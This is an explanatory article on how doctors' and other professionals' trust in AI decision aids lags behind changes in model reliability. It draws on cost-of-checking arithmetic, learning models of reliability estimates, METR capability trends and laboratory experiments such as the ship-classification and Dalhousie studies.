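# How professional trust in AI advice adjusts when the AI's reliability changes quickly

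## What it means to trust AI advice the right amount

Many professionals now use decision aids, software that gives them an alert, a score, a diagnosis or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Automation researchers have long studied how much people should rely on such advice. AI makes the question harder because the tool keeps changing. Developers replace the model behind a medical chatbot or a scan reader every few months, usually with a better one and occasionally with a worse one. Professionals base their opinion of the tool on experience, published studies and reputation, all of which may reflect a version no longer in use.

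Suppose one doctor tried a chatbot on some difficult cases two years ago, found errors in its answers, and stopped using it. Another started last month, liked the answers, and now acts on them without checking. Either could be right, depending on how often the current version answers that doctor's questions correctly and how much harm a mistake would do. Neither is in a good position to find out. The first doctor has real evidence, but about a model that its maker has probably withdrawn. The second has evidence about the current model, but only from a month of use, and will miss most of its errors by not checking the answers.

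*Reliability* is the share of cases of a given kind in which the AI's advice is correct. *Trust* is a person's attitude or belief about how much they can depend on the AI, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. *Reliance* is whether the person follows the advice, checks it or ignores it. *Calibration* is how closely the person's trust or reliance matches the AI's actual reliability.

The doctor who stopped may be showing *lingering distrust*, which means ignoring or rechecking a tool's advice because the tool used to be less reliable. The new user may be showing *premature reliance*, which means following a tool's advice unchecked before the tool is reliable enough at the task. Premature reliance differs from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows that it is wrong. A doctor can rely on a tool prematurely even when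 no available information contradicts its advice.

Trust and reliance need separate names because they do not always go together. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, still use observed reliance as a proxy for trust, on the ground that nobody has a definitive measure of trust itself.

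AI has no single reliability, because reliability depends on the version and the task. Even one version's reliability can vary among tasks of the same kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate of about one half describes few of the tasks well.

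### Aversion, appreciation and appropriate reliance

Earlier research often asked whether people generally trust algorithms too little or too much. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described *algorithm appreciation*, a preference in some settings for an algorithm's judgment over a human's. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, treats the two as patterns that depend on context rather than as opposing traits. When a tool changes, neither pattern is enough to show that someone has made a mistake. A doctor who stops using a tool after seeing it err is acting sensibly if the errors were frequent and the tool hasn't changed. Once a much better version arrives, continuing to avoid the tool becomes a mistake, even though the doctor's behaviour is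 the same.

Lee and See's 2004 account of trust in automation, as Schemmer and colleagues describe it, holds that trust should match the system's capabilities. It calls trust below that level distrust and trust above it over-trust. Lee and See did not define appropriate reliance outright, but gave misuse and disuse of automation as examples of inappropriate reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) sets out a definition that is now common, under which people rely appropriately when they agree with the AI's correct recommendations and disagree with its incorrect ones.

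That definition works for scoring an experiment, where the experimenter knows the answers. It is not much help to a doctor making a decision, who does not know which recommendations are wrong and can only choose whether to check them. It also counts a doctor as over-relying whenever unchecked advice turns out wrong, even if the tool errs once in ten thousand cases and a check would have taken an hour.

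### When a check is worth its cost

Let *r* be the AI's reliability on the kind of case at hand, *c* the cost of checking one piece of advice, and *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches. A doctor who skips the check pays nothing now and, on average, (1 − *r*)*L* later. A doctor who checks pays *c*. Skipping is therefore the cheaper policy when

(1 − *r*)*L* < *c*,

which puts the threshold at *r* = 1 − *c*/*L*. The rule rests on the assumption that a check catches every error.

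Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and an undetected error costs the equivalent of 100 minutes. The threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 95%.

- At a reliability of 98%, skipping the check costs 2 minutes a case on average and checking costs 5. A doctor who goes on checking wastes 3 minutes a case.
- At 85%, skipping costs 15 minutes a case on average and checking still costs 5. A doctor who skips the check loses 10.

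The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If an undetected error means a loss of 1,000 minutes, the doctor should check any tool that is less than 99.5% reliable. If the loss is 20 minutes, as it might be for a clumsy sentence in a routine letter, 75% is good enough. So a doctor can be right to check a tool for one job but not for another, even if it is equally reliable at both. Survey questions about whether doctors "trust AI" will not capture this difference.

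A needless check wastes at most the time it takes, here 5 minutes, while skipping a needed check can lose up to 95, so in a single case premature reliance is often much the worse error. But wasting 3 minutes on each of 20 cases takes an hour out of a doctor's day. Lingering distrust can waste more time still if the doctor stops using the chatbot instead of rechecking its advice. Suppose that doctor's unaided answers are right 90% of the time and an error loses the same amount of time whoever makes it. Errors then lose an average of 10 minutes a case when the doctor works alone, against 2 when the doctor follows a 98% reliable tool unchecked. The difference of 8 minutes a case is close to what the careless doctor loses when the tool is 85% reliable.

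It is generous to assume that a check catches every error. If it catches only a fraction *d* of them, the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*dL*). With *d* at one half, the threshold falls from 95% to 90%, because a less effective check is worth doing in fewer cases. The value of *d* may also change with the tool. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes how clinicians are turning from decision-makers into reviewers of AI output. It warns that people monitor automated systems less well when the systems are highly reliable, and that they over-rely on automation particularly under time pressure and heavy workload. As a tool improves, its remaining errors may therefore become harder to catch.

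Doctors can also do better than applying one threshold to every case if they can tell easy cases from hard ones. Imagine a tool that is right 90% of the time overall, but 99% of the time on common complaints and 81% on unusual ones, with equal numbers of each. A doctor who knows only the average should check every case, which takes 5 minutes each. One who knows the split can check only the unusual complaints and lose an average of 1 minute to errors on each common one, which brings the overall average down to 3 minutes per case. Schemmer and colleagues draw a more general distinction between systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, and random errors, which do not. If all the errors are random, the best a person can do is follow whichever is better on average, the human or the AI. A new version may change the pattern of errors as well as the average, so what a doctor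 has learned about where the old version goes wrong may no longer apply.

### Two measures of reliance

To test whether people can tell good advice from bad, experimenters usually ask for an answer, show the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. The informative cases are those where the advice differs from the person's first answer. When the two match, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, nobody can know whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

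Here is an invented example. A doctor answers the same yes-or-no question, whether an X-ray shows a fracture, for 200 patients. In 130 cases the doctor and the AI are both right from the start, and in 10 they are both wrong. The other 60 fall into four cells:

| | Switches to the AI's answer | Keeps own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor first wrong, AI right | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Doctor first right, AI wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |

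*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in the upper row in which the doctor switched, or 24 out of 40 (60%). *Relative self-reliance* is the share in the lower row in which the doctor did not switch, or 15 out of 20 (75%). A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both. Neither number means much without the other, because someone who always follows the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never follows it would score the reverse.

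In the same figures, the doctor alone was right in 150 of 200 cases, or 75%, and the AI was right in 170, or 85%. With advice, the doctor was right in 169 cases, or 84.5%, which is much better than working alone but slightly worse than following the AI every time. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who, with advice, beat both their own unaided score and the AI's, so this doctor would narrowly fail to qualify.

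If the developer then releases a version that is right 95% of the time, and the doctor keeps switching and holding firm at the same rates, the doctor's final score rises only to about 88%. The gap between the doctor and the tool grows from half a percentage point to about seven, because habits that suited the old version well enough now amount to lingering distrust of the new one.

Real scores can be much lower than the invented ones. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people from an online panel judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. With plain AI advice, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. When the interface also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, relative AI reliance rose to about 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and relative self-reliance hardly changed. Average trust ratings were almost identical in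 the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a survey of trust alone would not have detected the change in behaviour. The AI's reliability also depended heavily on the choice of cases. It was 86% accurate on reviews of this kind, but the experimenters picked the test reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

Both measures have limits that matter for professionals. They require the person to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and the doctor who checks nothing never forms one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also requires an initial answer, but it compares people with a stricter benchmark, the best possible combination of the information in their own prediction and the AI's. The measures also leave out the time people spend checking. Most of the evidence comes from people with no professional stake in the task. Of the 22 experiments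 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

Henrique and Santos propose a different measure, the total reward that the best decisions would have earned minus the reward that the human and the AI earned together. They note that it can be computed only for decisions already made, which is also true of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. All three measures describe how well a person judged the AI version they were using at the time, so the faster the versions change, the sooner the results stop being informative.

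### How fast reliability moves

The best-known measure of the pace comes from software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled human takes to finish it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. This is partly because models were outgrowing the tests. In May, METR warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the November update adds much longer ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's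 original plot as four months and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. In January, METR (2026) had given a longer doubling time for its whole record, about 196 days, or six and a half months.

The trend is more certain than any single point on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

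People who track AI capabilities for a living have trouble keeping up, and a doctor who last checked two years ago has far less information. On January 14, 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. By early March Cotra, who was then working at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the January forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

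However, the software figure cannot be applied to medicine. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even in the new update, AI has lagged on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Even within software, a doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

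Time horizons are also hard to use with the checking rule. A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but a doctor deciding whether to skip a check cares about success rates above 95%. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, but not for 99%, which would take many more tasks, all of them very short. So a doubling of the horizon does not imply any particular fall in the error rate on a fixed medical question.

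Medical comparisons tend to test AI tools against doctors rather than against earlier versions of the same tools. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports on a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step. On complex cases, it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. This is good evidence that the best medical tools are now strong on such cases, and it gives the doctor who stopped using them a reason to reconsider. But it doesn't show how quickly the tool has improved. Testing successive versions on the same cases, preferably ordinary ones, would show how quickly an old impression goes out of date.

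As an invented example, suppose a tool starts with an error rate of 15% on some medical task and the rate halves every six months. With the figures used above, checking every answer is worthwhile for about nine and a half months and wastes time after that. After two years the error rate is just under 1%, and checking every answer wastes about 4 minutes a case. Because the change is gradual, a doctor who sees a few such cases a week could easily miss it. A bad update can change the error rate much more abruptly. If a new version raises it from 2% back to 15% overnight, a doctor who had rightly stopped checking loses 10 minutes a case from the next morning until enough errors come to light.

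## Mathematical models of how people learn that reliability has changed

How quickly a doctor recognizes that an update has made an AI tool better or worse depends on how much each new case changes the doctor's opinion of the tool. Psychologists have measured such changes case by case outside medicine. In three experiments by Jack Hutchinson and colleagues, students classified ships with the help of an automated aid whose reliability changed without notice. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) used the data to compare mathematical models of how the students learned.

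### The ship experiments

For each ship, the student used a set of rules to pick one of six types, stated their confidence, saw the aid's answer, and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the correct answer, and the student moved a slider to estimate the probability that the aid's next answer would be correct. Asking for a probability was sensible because trust ratings can stay flat while reliability changes, as they did in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*.

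Of 260 students, 20 gave answers suggesting that they were not engaging with the slider, and the analysis covers the other 240. Each student worked under one of eight conditions:

| Condition | Reliability of the aid |
|---|---|
| High start | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| Low start | 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| Constant | 75% for 160 ships |
| Alternating from high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 ships each |
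| Alternating from low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 ships each |
| Large drop | 90% for 40 ships, 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
| Medium drop | 90% for 40 ships, 50% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
| Small drop | 90% for 40 ships, 70% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

The experimenters told only the students in the three drop conditions about the aid's reliability in advance, saying that it had been right 90% of the time.

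On average, the students' estimates of the aid's reliability moved towards the true value but lagged behind it and did not fully catch up. The aid's latest answer also strongly affected the next estimate. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) report in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* that a period of low reliability lowered the students' estimates even after the aid had become highly reliable again. This happened even though the students saw the correct answer after every ship, and few doctors get such feedback after every case. Students accepted more advice when they rated the aid as more reliable than themselves, but a period of low reliability made their estimates and their acceptance of advice diverge. A model of the estimates therefore only partly describes how people use a tool's advice, although it does describe their beliefs about the tool.

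### How the models work

The simplest model is *Bayesian counting*. A person starts with an opinion worth a certain number of imaginary cases, *p* right and *q* wrong, and adds each real case to the tally. The estimate is

(*p* + number right) / (*p* + *q* + number right + number wrong).

Counting gives every case the same weight, however old it is. Suppose the aid gets 24 of the first 40 ships right (60%), then improves and gets 38 of the next 40 right (95%). Ignoring the person's starting opinion, the estimate is 62 out of 80, or about 78%. If the person had seen 400 ships at the old reliability instead of 40, the estimate after the same improvement would be only about 63%. Counting is the right method for a tool whose reliability never changes, but when reliability does change, it makes the most experienced users the slowest to adjust.

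The *delta rule* lets old cases fade:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate).

After each case, a person moves their estimate of the AI's reliability part of the way toward the outcome, which is 100% if the advice was right and 0% if it was wrong. The *learning rate* is the fraction of the gap they close. If the estimate is 60% and the learning rate is 0.03, correct advice raises the estimate by 3% of 40 points, to 61.2%, and wrong advice lowers it by 3% of 60 points, to 58.2%. Each new case reduces the weight of every earlier case by 3%, so a case from 100 cases ago counts for about a twentieth as much as the latest. The length of a person's experience doesn't affect how fast they adjust.

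Under the *two-speed delta rule*, a person keeps two running estimates, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. The person normally uses the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than some threshold, which suggests that something has changed. In the condition that alternated from high reliability, the students' average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and their average threshold was 30 percentage points. For someone with exactly those values and both estimates at 95%, a single error lowers the slow estimate to 92% and the fast one to 62%. The gap is just over 30 points, so the person now puts the aid's reliability at 62%. After one correct answer, the gap narrows to 17 points and the person returns to the slow estimate of 92%.

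Under the same rule, people respond more slowly to good news. If both estimates start at 60%, the aid must be right six times in a row before they differ by more than 30 points. The person then switches to the fast estimate, which is 97%, but after three more correct answers the two are close enough that the person returns to the slow estimate, at about 70%. The fast estimate makes people react sharply to a surprise but does little to help them recognize a lasting improvement sooner.

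The last of the main models follows the motto "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". A person keeps their estimate of the aid's reliability until it fits recent cases so badly that it seems broken. They then decide whether the aid changed at some point and, if so, count only the cases since. If later evidence persuades them that there was no change, they count the older cases again. Their estimates stay flat for long periods and then move in steps.

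### Which model fits

Strickland and colleagues fitted these models to each student's estimates, along with three models based on recalling past cases and a baseline with no learning. They penalised models with more adjustable numbers, since those can fit almost anything. The two-speed rule fitted best in seven of the eight conditions. In the eighth, where reliability alternated, starting low, the best fit came from a model in which people recall a single past case, usually a recent one. When one student with unusual answers was excluded, the two-speed rule fitted best there too. The ordinary delta rule did fairly well, but could not reproduce both the strong effect of the latest answer and the slow drift over dozens of ships.

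Across the eight conditions, the average slow learning rate was between about 0.01 and 0.04, and the average fast rate between 0.11 and 0.44. Individuals varied a great deal. 83% of students had a clear best-fitting model. Among them, the share best described by a no-learning model ranged from under 10% to 47% across conditions. It was highest in the small-drop condition, where there was less to notice. Bayesian counting best described at most 9% in any condition.

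Some of the apparent non-learners may not have been trying, as Strickland and colleagues point out. Others may have learned something too small to report. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI assistant for ten cases on each of three tasks, at a fixed reliability of 30%, 60% or 90%. Before each task, participants said what they would believe if the next answer turned out right and what they would believe if it turned out wrong. From these answers, the experimenters calculated how many imaginary cases each person's starting opinion was equivalent to, and so how far Bayesian counting would move it. Counting is a fair standard here because reliability stayed constant within each task. People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as Bayesian counting would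 have moved them.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a later reanalysis by the same researchers, found that this average combines two kinds of response. After feedback, 67% of the estimates did not change. The rest moved by about 95% of the Bayesian step, although excluding the estimates that did not move inevitably raises that figure. The reanalysis cannot distinguish people who learned nothing from people who rounded away a small change. The delta rule suggests that rounding could explain many of the unchanged estimates. At an estimate of 90% and a learning rate of 0.03, a correct answer raises the estimate by 0.3 of a percentage point, and few people would bother to move a slider by that much.

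People also carried their opinions from one task to the next. Someone who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher, even though the tasks, which included checking grammar and planning trips, had little in common. Similarly, a doctor who learned to distrust a chatbot's letters might start out too sceptical of its diagnoses.

People can learn when to trust a tool as well as how much. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's stated confidence in each answer and asked them to judge whether the answer was right. The AI was right half the time, so they could succeed only by learning what its confidence meant. A form of the delta rule described the learning well. It assumes that people adjust their general trust in the AI and the weight they give to its confidence after each case, with separate learning rates for the AI's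 successes and errors. Within 50 cases, people who faced an overconfident AI went from 55% correct judgments to 87%. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, they improved only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them never properly learned the pattern. So people can adapt to a new version that overstates its confidence more than the old one, at least with immediate feedback, but many will struggle if the meaning of a familiar signal reverses.

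### How long the lag lasts

The slow learning rates give a rough idea of how long an outdated opinion lasts. The calculations below are illustrations, not findings about clinicians, because the rate comes from students who did one task and got feedback within moments. Doctors see cases days apart among many other duties, and Strickland and colleagues suggest that people under a heavy workload may temporarily stop updating their opinion of a tool.

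At a learning rate of 0.03, each verified case closes, on average, 3% of the remaining gap between the estimate and the true reliability. The gap halves after about 23 cases (0.97²³ ≈ 0.5), compared with 69 cases at a rate of 0.01 and 17 at 0.04. If a tool's reliability jumps from 60% to 95%, the gap starts at 35 points. After 40 cases at a rate of 0.03, about 10 points remain, and the estimate is about 85%.

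A doctor who verifies five cases a week reaches 23 cases in less than five weeks. After six months, the doctor has verified 130 cases and only 2% of the gap is left. For a doctor who verifies one case a week, 45% is left after six months. At this learning rate, the number of cases a doctor verifies therefore matters more than any stubbornness in learning from them.

When a tool improves steadily rather than suddenly, a doctor's estimate of its reliability eventually remains about 32 cases behind the true value. That lag is six or seven weeks for a doctor who verifies five cases a week and more than seven months for one who verifies one a week.

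The lag can also delay a change in behaviour more in one direction than in the other. In the earlier example, checking stopped being worthwhile once reliability passed 95%. Suppose a doctor correctly estimates a tool's reliability at 98%, and an update cuts it to 85%. At a learning rate of 0.03, the estimate falls below 95% after about 9 cases, and the doctor starts checking again. If the estimate settles at 85% and a later update restores the tool's reliability to 98%, the estimate takes about 48 cases to rise back above 95%. The learning rate is the same in both directions, but the return takes longer because the threshold is 3 points below the higher reliability and 10 points above the lower one.

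A delta rule with a single learning rate can make trust fall quickly and recover slowly, even though it gives errors and successes the same weight. This complicates the common view that the pattern arises because errors impress people more than successes. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports an experiment in which 75 people tried to recognise pictures with an automated aid and rated their trust in it after each of 40 attempts. Trust fell by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points on a 100-point scale after wrong advice and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 after correct advice. The rule gives similar changes at a trust level of 75 and a learning rate of 0.05, where an error lowers trust by 3.75 points and a success raises it by 1.25, because an error is the bigger surprise. The rule does not explain why trust fell further when the person's final answer was also wrong than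 when the person had overruled the bad advice, since the aid had made the same mistake in both cases.

A high learning rate helps people notice a change in reliability sooner, but it also makes their estimate fluctuate when reliability is constant. For a tool that is steadily 95% reliable, a delta-rule estimate with a learning rate of 0.35 is typically off by about 10 percentage points, compared with less than 3 at a rate of 0.03. Someone who learns slowly may therefore be making a reasonable trade of speed for precision.

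### The limit for a perfect learner

Even someone who remembered every case and made no mistakes of reasoning would need a lot of evidence to notice a modest change. Suppose an old version is right 90% of the time and a new one 95%. The number of verified cases needed for each version is approximately

*n* = [1.96 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² / (*b* − *a*)²,

where *a* and *b* are the two reliabilities and *m* is their average. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of seeing a difference between two equally good versions. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 0.90 and 0.95, the answer is about 434 cases per version. At five verified cases a week, the new version alone would take 20 months, by which time its developer would probably have replaced it.

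A large change is much easier to see. Telling 60% from 95% takes about 21 cases per version, or a month at the same pace. The hard part is noticing improvements in a tool that is already good:

| Error rate, old and new version | Verified cases per version | Time at five a week |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 199 | 9 months |
| 10% and 5% | 434 | 20 months |
| 4% and 2% | about 1,140 | more than 4 years |
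| 2% and 1% | about 2,320 | nearly 9 years |

Every row describes a halving of the error rate and requires roughly 60 to 70 errors in total across the two versions. Successes are so common under both versions that each one provides little evidence about which version produced it. Almost all the information comes from the errors, which take longer to accumulate when the tool is better. The students in the ship experiments lagged even though the changes they faced were mostly much larger than these, with shifts of up to 60 points.

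Doctors are not running trials, and can act on a good guess when deciding whether to check the next answer. Suppose a doctor knew that a new version was equally likely to be 90% or 95% reliable, and only had to choose between the two figures. About 76 verified cases, or 15 weeks' worth, would let them choose correctly roughly four times in five. This standard is much less demanding than a trial's, but a real doctor does not start out knowing the two possible figures.

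People who are watching for a decline in an aid's reliability can detect a fairly small one within 100 cases. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. They checked each of its answers and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable. When the aid started at 90% reliability, a drop of about 4.6 percentage points was enough for half of them to report a failure within 100 cases. For half to report one within 20 cases, the drop would have had to be about 16 points, but this figure is an extrapolation because the largest drop in the experiment was 10 points.

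When the aid started at 75% reliability, a drop of only 2.5 points was enough for people to detect within 100 cases. Tan and colleagues suggest that people who have come to expect high reliability dismiss early errors as chance. But some of the apparently better detection at 75% came from a greater willingness to report a failure, even when there was none. According to the fitted model, about 31% of people whose aid started at 75% would report a nonexistent failure within 100 cases, compared with 9% of those whose aid started at 90%.

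### Learning from only some of the cases

All these calculations count verified cases and assume that those cases are typical of the tool's work. That assumption fails when a doctor's opinion of the tool determines which cases the doctor verifies.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called one form of this problem the *hot stove effect*. Someone who has a bad experience with an option avoids it and so never finds out whether the experience was typical, whereas someone whose impression is too good keeps choosing the option and eventually learns the truth.

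If many doctors each try an 80% reliable tool on three cases, and those who see any error then stop using it, about 49% will stop. The tool was right in 59% of the cases these doctors saw, on average, and their estimates of its reliability stay at that level. The other 51% keep using the tool and eventually learn that it is 80% reliable. The average estimate across all the doctors is then about 70%, although each has drawn a fair conclusion from what they saw. If the developer later releases a version that is 98% reliable, the doctors who stopped will not see the evidence that it has improved.

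*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) extends the theory to people who try an option less often after a bad impression but don't give it up completely, and finds that the bias remains. It also shows that adaptive sampling can produce beliefs that seem biased even in a Bayesian learner. Doctors' distrust of a tool can therefore persist because they reasonably use it less after it disappoints them, even if they don't have a low learning rate or a particular aversion to machine error.

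Doctors who keep using a tool can still misjudge its reliability if they verify only the advice they disagree with. In the earlier example of 200 X-rays, the AI made 30 errors, 20 where the doctor disagreed with it and 10 where both were wrong. A doctor who checks the disagreements and assumes the agreed answers are correct will find only the 20 and estimate the AI's reliability at 90% instead of 85%. If the doctor remembers only the 60 disputed cases, the estimate falls to 67%. The shared errors are the hardest to find. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) reports that people who saw the AI confirm their first judgment became very sure of it, though sometimes both were wrong.

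Checking a random sample of cases, including those where the advice looks fine, would remove this distortion but not the delay. A doctor who gets 50 pieces of advice a week and verifies one in ten at random is back to five verified cases a week. A doctor who verifies nothing has no outcomes to learn from. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback on their answers found an assistant that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right.

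## Laboratory experiments in which the advice gets better or worse

Psychologists at Dalhousie University in Canada have published three studies of what happens when an automated aid gradually improves or deteriorates. Their results seem to contradict the ship experiments, in which students' estimates followed the aid's reliability with a lag. In the Dalhousie studies, people's trust ratings often did not change with the aid's reliability, and in one case they moved in the opposite direction. Differences in what the researchers measured and what participants could see explain much of the conflict.

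### The Dalhousie experiments

All three studies use much the same task. The participant plays a geologist, looks at a picture made of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49, and says which colour is more common. An automated aid also gives an answer. The pictures come in six blocks of 50, and the aid's reliability usually changes by 10 percentage points from one block to the next. Every 10 pictures, the participant uses a slider to rate how much they agree that they can trust the aid.

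Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, gave 53 people an aid that rose from 50% reliability to 100% and 45 people one that fell from 100% to 50%. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might change, but not in which direction, and they never learned whether an answer was right. Trust fell after a while when the aid got worse. It also fell when the aid improved, and it did not recover even during the last 50 pictures, when the aid made no mistakes.

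An aid that is right half the time on questions with two possible answers is no better than a coin toss, so these participants had good reason to dismiss it at first. In a blog post about the experiment, Dalhousie University researchers suggest that people who decide the aid is no help stop paying attention to it and, without feedback, never find out that it has improved.

Even someone who kept paying attention had little to go on, because the only clue was how often the aid agreed with them. If a person is right in a share *u* of cases, the aid is right in a share *r*, and their errors are unrelated, they agree in a share

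*ur* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*).

A person who is right 70% of the time agrees with an aid that guesses at random on 50% of the pictures, and with a perfect aid on 70%. The person still disagrees with the perfect aid on 30% of the pictures, and may well blame the aid each time.

Rittenberg and colleagues then gave another 49 people an aid that started at 70% reliability, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that an aid should be about 70% reliable before people start using it. That figure matches an older rule of thumb that an aid may leave people worse off than having none if its reliability is below a threshold, which *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* puts at 70–75%.

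The experiment is weak evidence for such a threshold in first impressions. The researchers recruited the 70% group separately instead of randomly assigning people to the two starting points, and the groups differed from the start. In the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than the earlier group had trusted an aid no more accurate than a coin toss.

People's accuracy did not match their trust ratings either. In the group that started at 50%, accuracy rose while trust fell. In the group that started at 70%, trust rose but accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%, even when following the aid every time would have produced a perfect score. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a similar pattern in other research. People rely more on more reliable aids, but the more reliable the aid, the further their reliance falls below the level that would serve them best.

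In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli measured reliance directly by asking participants for an answer both before and after the advice. They analysed 80 online participants, after excluding people whose first answers were little better than chance. Trust ratings stayed flat whether the aid was improving or deteriorating. When the aid disagreed with their first answer, participants switched more often over time with the improving aid (up about 2 percentage points per block) and less often with the deteriorating one (down about 3). Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

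In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) showed another 80 people the right answer after every picture, to test whether trust would follow reliability if people could see the outcomes. Trust ratings still did not change over the six blocks in either group, but they were higher throughout among people who had started with a perfect aid. By the end, these people's aid was no better than chance, yet they rated it higher than the other group rated an aid that was now perfect. First impressions had led the first group to trust the aid too much and the second to trust it too little.

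### The gap between ratings and behaviour

One interpretation of these studies is that people adjust how they use an aid even when they don't change what they say about it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because accuracy can follow an aid's reliability without any adjustment. Suppose a person switches to the aid's answer in a fixed share *s* of disagreements. Their final accuracy is then

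(1 − *s*)*u* + *sr*.

With *u* at 70% and *s* at 50%, final accuracy rises from 60% to 85% as the aid's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, even though the person has learned nothing about the aid. The accuracy results of Rittenberg and colleagues therefore show that people used the aid, but they don't show whether people used it more as it improved.

By the same formula, people's accuracy follows the aid's more closely when they switch more often. Holland and Neyedli found the closer link in the group that started with a perfect aid. That group also gave higher trust ratings, so the ratings and the behaviour may have agreed in that respect after all.

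Switching rates are better evidence, but they can also change without any learning. Someone who is right 70% of the time is right in 70% of their disagreements with an aid that guesses at random between two answers, but in none of their disagreements with a perfect aid. If people are less sure of themselves when they are wrong, they might switch in 50% of the disagreements where they are wrong and 40% of those where they are right. Overall switching would then rise from 43% to 50% as the aid went from random to perfect, even if their opinion of it never changed. Holland, Perry and Neyedli observed a rise of only about 10 points over the whole session. Separate switching rates for right and wrong first answers, as in relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, would show how much of that rise was real adjustment.

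Whatever the cause, people's trust ratings stayed the same while their use of the advice changed. A hospital that asks its doctors every year whether they trust a tool could get the same average each time, even as the doctors come to follow much more or much less of its advice. Trust can also fall as an aid becomes more helpful, as it did for the people described above.

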